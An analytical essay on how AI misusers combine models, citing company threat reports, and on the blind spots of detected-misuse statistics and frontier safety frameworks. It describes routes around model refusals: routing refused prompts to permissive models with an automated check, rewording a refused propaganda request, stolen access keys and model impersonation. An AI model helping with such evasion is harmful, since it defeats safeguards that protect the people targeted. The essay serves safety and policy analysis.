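Reports from AI companies show that some people who misuse AI combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

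Anthropic describes several other combinations in its September report. The table includes the most likely reason for each choice, though the companies could rarely see people's actual reasons.

| Misuser | Tools | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese influence campaign | ChatGPT for editing reports, and models run locally, especially Chinese ones | Local models don't depend on a foreign company's permission |
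| Platform serving virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable | Claude, with prompts it would refuse sent to more permissive models | The strongest model where possible, a permissive one where necessary |
| Network of more than 20 dating apps | Claude for conversations, a small model for suggested replies, an image model for pictures, and real people for video calls | A suitable tool for each task |
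| Lone political hacker | Claude through stolen access keys, and free attack software | Low cost, and traffic that seemed to come from the keys' owners |
| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Claude to write surveillance software, and local models to run it | Strong programming help, and a system that no outside company could switch off |

The virologists' platform closely resembles the hacking tool. The platform's developers wrote an automatic test that failed if a prompt Claude would refuse went to Claude instead of another model. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm, but its safeguards could block only the part of their work that went through Claude.

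No single rule explains how attackers choose models. The stolen keys were cheap, but a criminal group also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all unsuccessful, presumably because it expected the model to be more capable.

Other misusers kept using a model they already knew. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, even though the safeguards limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models. Changing a request can also be easier than switching models. When Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian propaganda operation, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

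The hackers in the report also relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and outdated software. AI mainly made this work faster and cheaper. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes similarly ordinary uses. People running fake social media accounts asked ChatGPT for posts, code to automate their logins and help with reports on their work.

Users may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. A criminal group did the opposite, selling cheap access to "Claude" but providing answers from another model.

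### Cases the companies can't see

These reports are good evidence that some people combine models, but they don't establish how many do, because a company can report only the misuse it detects, mostly on its own service. People who use only local models never appear in the reports.

Suppose 1,000 people use AI for hacking in a year. Of these, 200 use only Company A's model, 100 use it together with a local model, and 700 use only local models. If Company A catches a tenth of its users in this group, its report will describe 30 people, 20 of whom used only its model. A reader might conclude that two-thirds of people who use AI for hacking rely on that model alone, when the true figure is 20%.

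If the company improved its safeguards and 150 of the 200 switched to local models, the next report would describe only 15 people, half as many as before, even though nobody had given up hacking.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still finding many cases of AI misuse in 2026. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, was therefore too pessimistic in predicting that by then threat actors would run their models locally, where AI companies could no longer observe them. But these cases don't show how many other people had already stopped using the companies' models.

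The companies also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A separate Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That study avoids relying on a few striking cases, but it includes only people whom Anthropic's automatic systems or investigators caught.

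The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts in its September report. But a report on detected misuse includes only the cases the company caught, so it can't show how many it missed. The virologists' platform also regained access to Claude within days of losing its accounts.

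### Plausibility in AI safety frameworks

AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks in documents often called safety frameworks. These have to limit what the company tests for, and one way to do so is to include only plausible risks. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a type of risk only if it meets several conditions. One is plausibility, which means that somebody can identify a path by which AI could cause severe harm. The harm doesn't need to have happened before or to be more likely than other harms.

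*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An attacker may find it easier to do harm outside those categories.

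Companies still have good reasons to use a fixed list. Skilled testers are scarce, so a company that tried to examine every imaginable misuse would examine none of them well. Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert for one scenario. Catastrophic harms also deserve more attention than minor ones. A short list lets a company repeat the same tests on each new model and notice when a result gets worse.

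The cases from 2026 suggest that it is safer to filter scenarios by which methods have been common than by how skilled attackers used to be. Murray and colleagues favoured methods that had been common in the past, and the hackers Anthropic caught were using common methods. But the lone hacker with the stolen keys got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and Anthropic says that kind of campaign would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. A company that had excluded this scenario because it believed one amateur could not run such a campaign would have been relying on an outdated assumption.

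If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the starting number of attackers is zero, and no percentage increase will change that, a difficulty Murray and colleagues recognised. A tester can instead ask what an amateur could do with the new model, without first estimating how many would try. A company could spend most of its testing time on known methods and let its red team use the rest to look for any serious harm, including harms not on the list.

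Several frameworks also measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. This makes sense for a single company, because people who can get the same help elsewhere lose little when its model refuses. But Stelling and colleagues warned that this approach could weaken standards across the industry.

Suppose three companies have equally capable models whose safeguards each take 100 hours to defeat, and no other model is as good. One company relaxes its safeguards so that they take only 20 hours to defeat. The other two can now correctly say that their stricter safeguards no longer stop anyone, and relax theirs to 20 hours as well. If the first company then restores its original safeguards, misusers will still need only 20 hours, because they can use either of the other two models.
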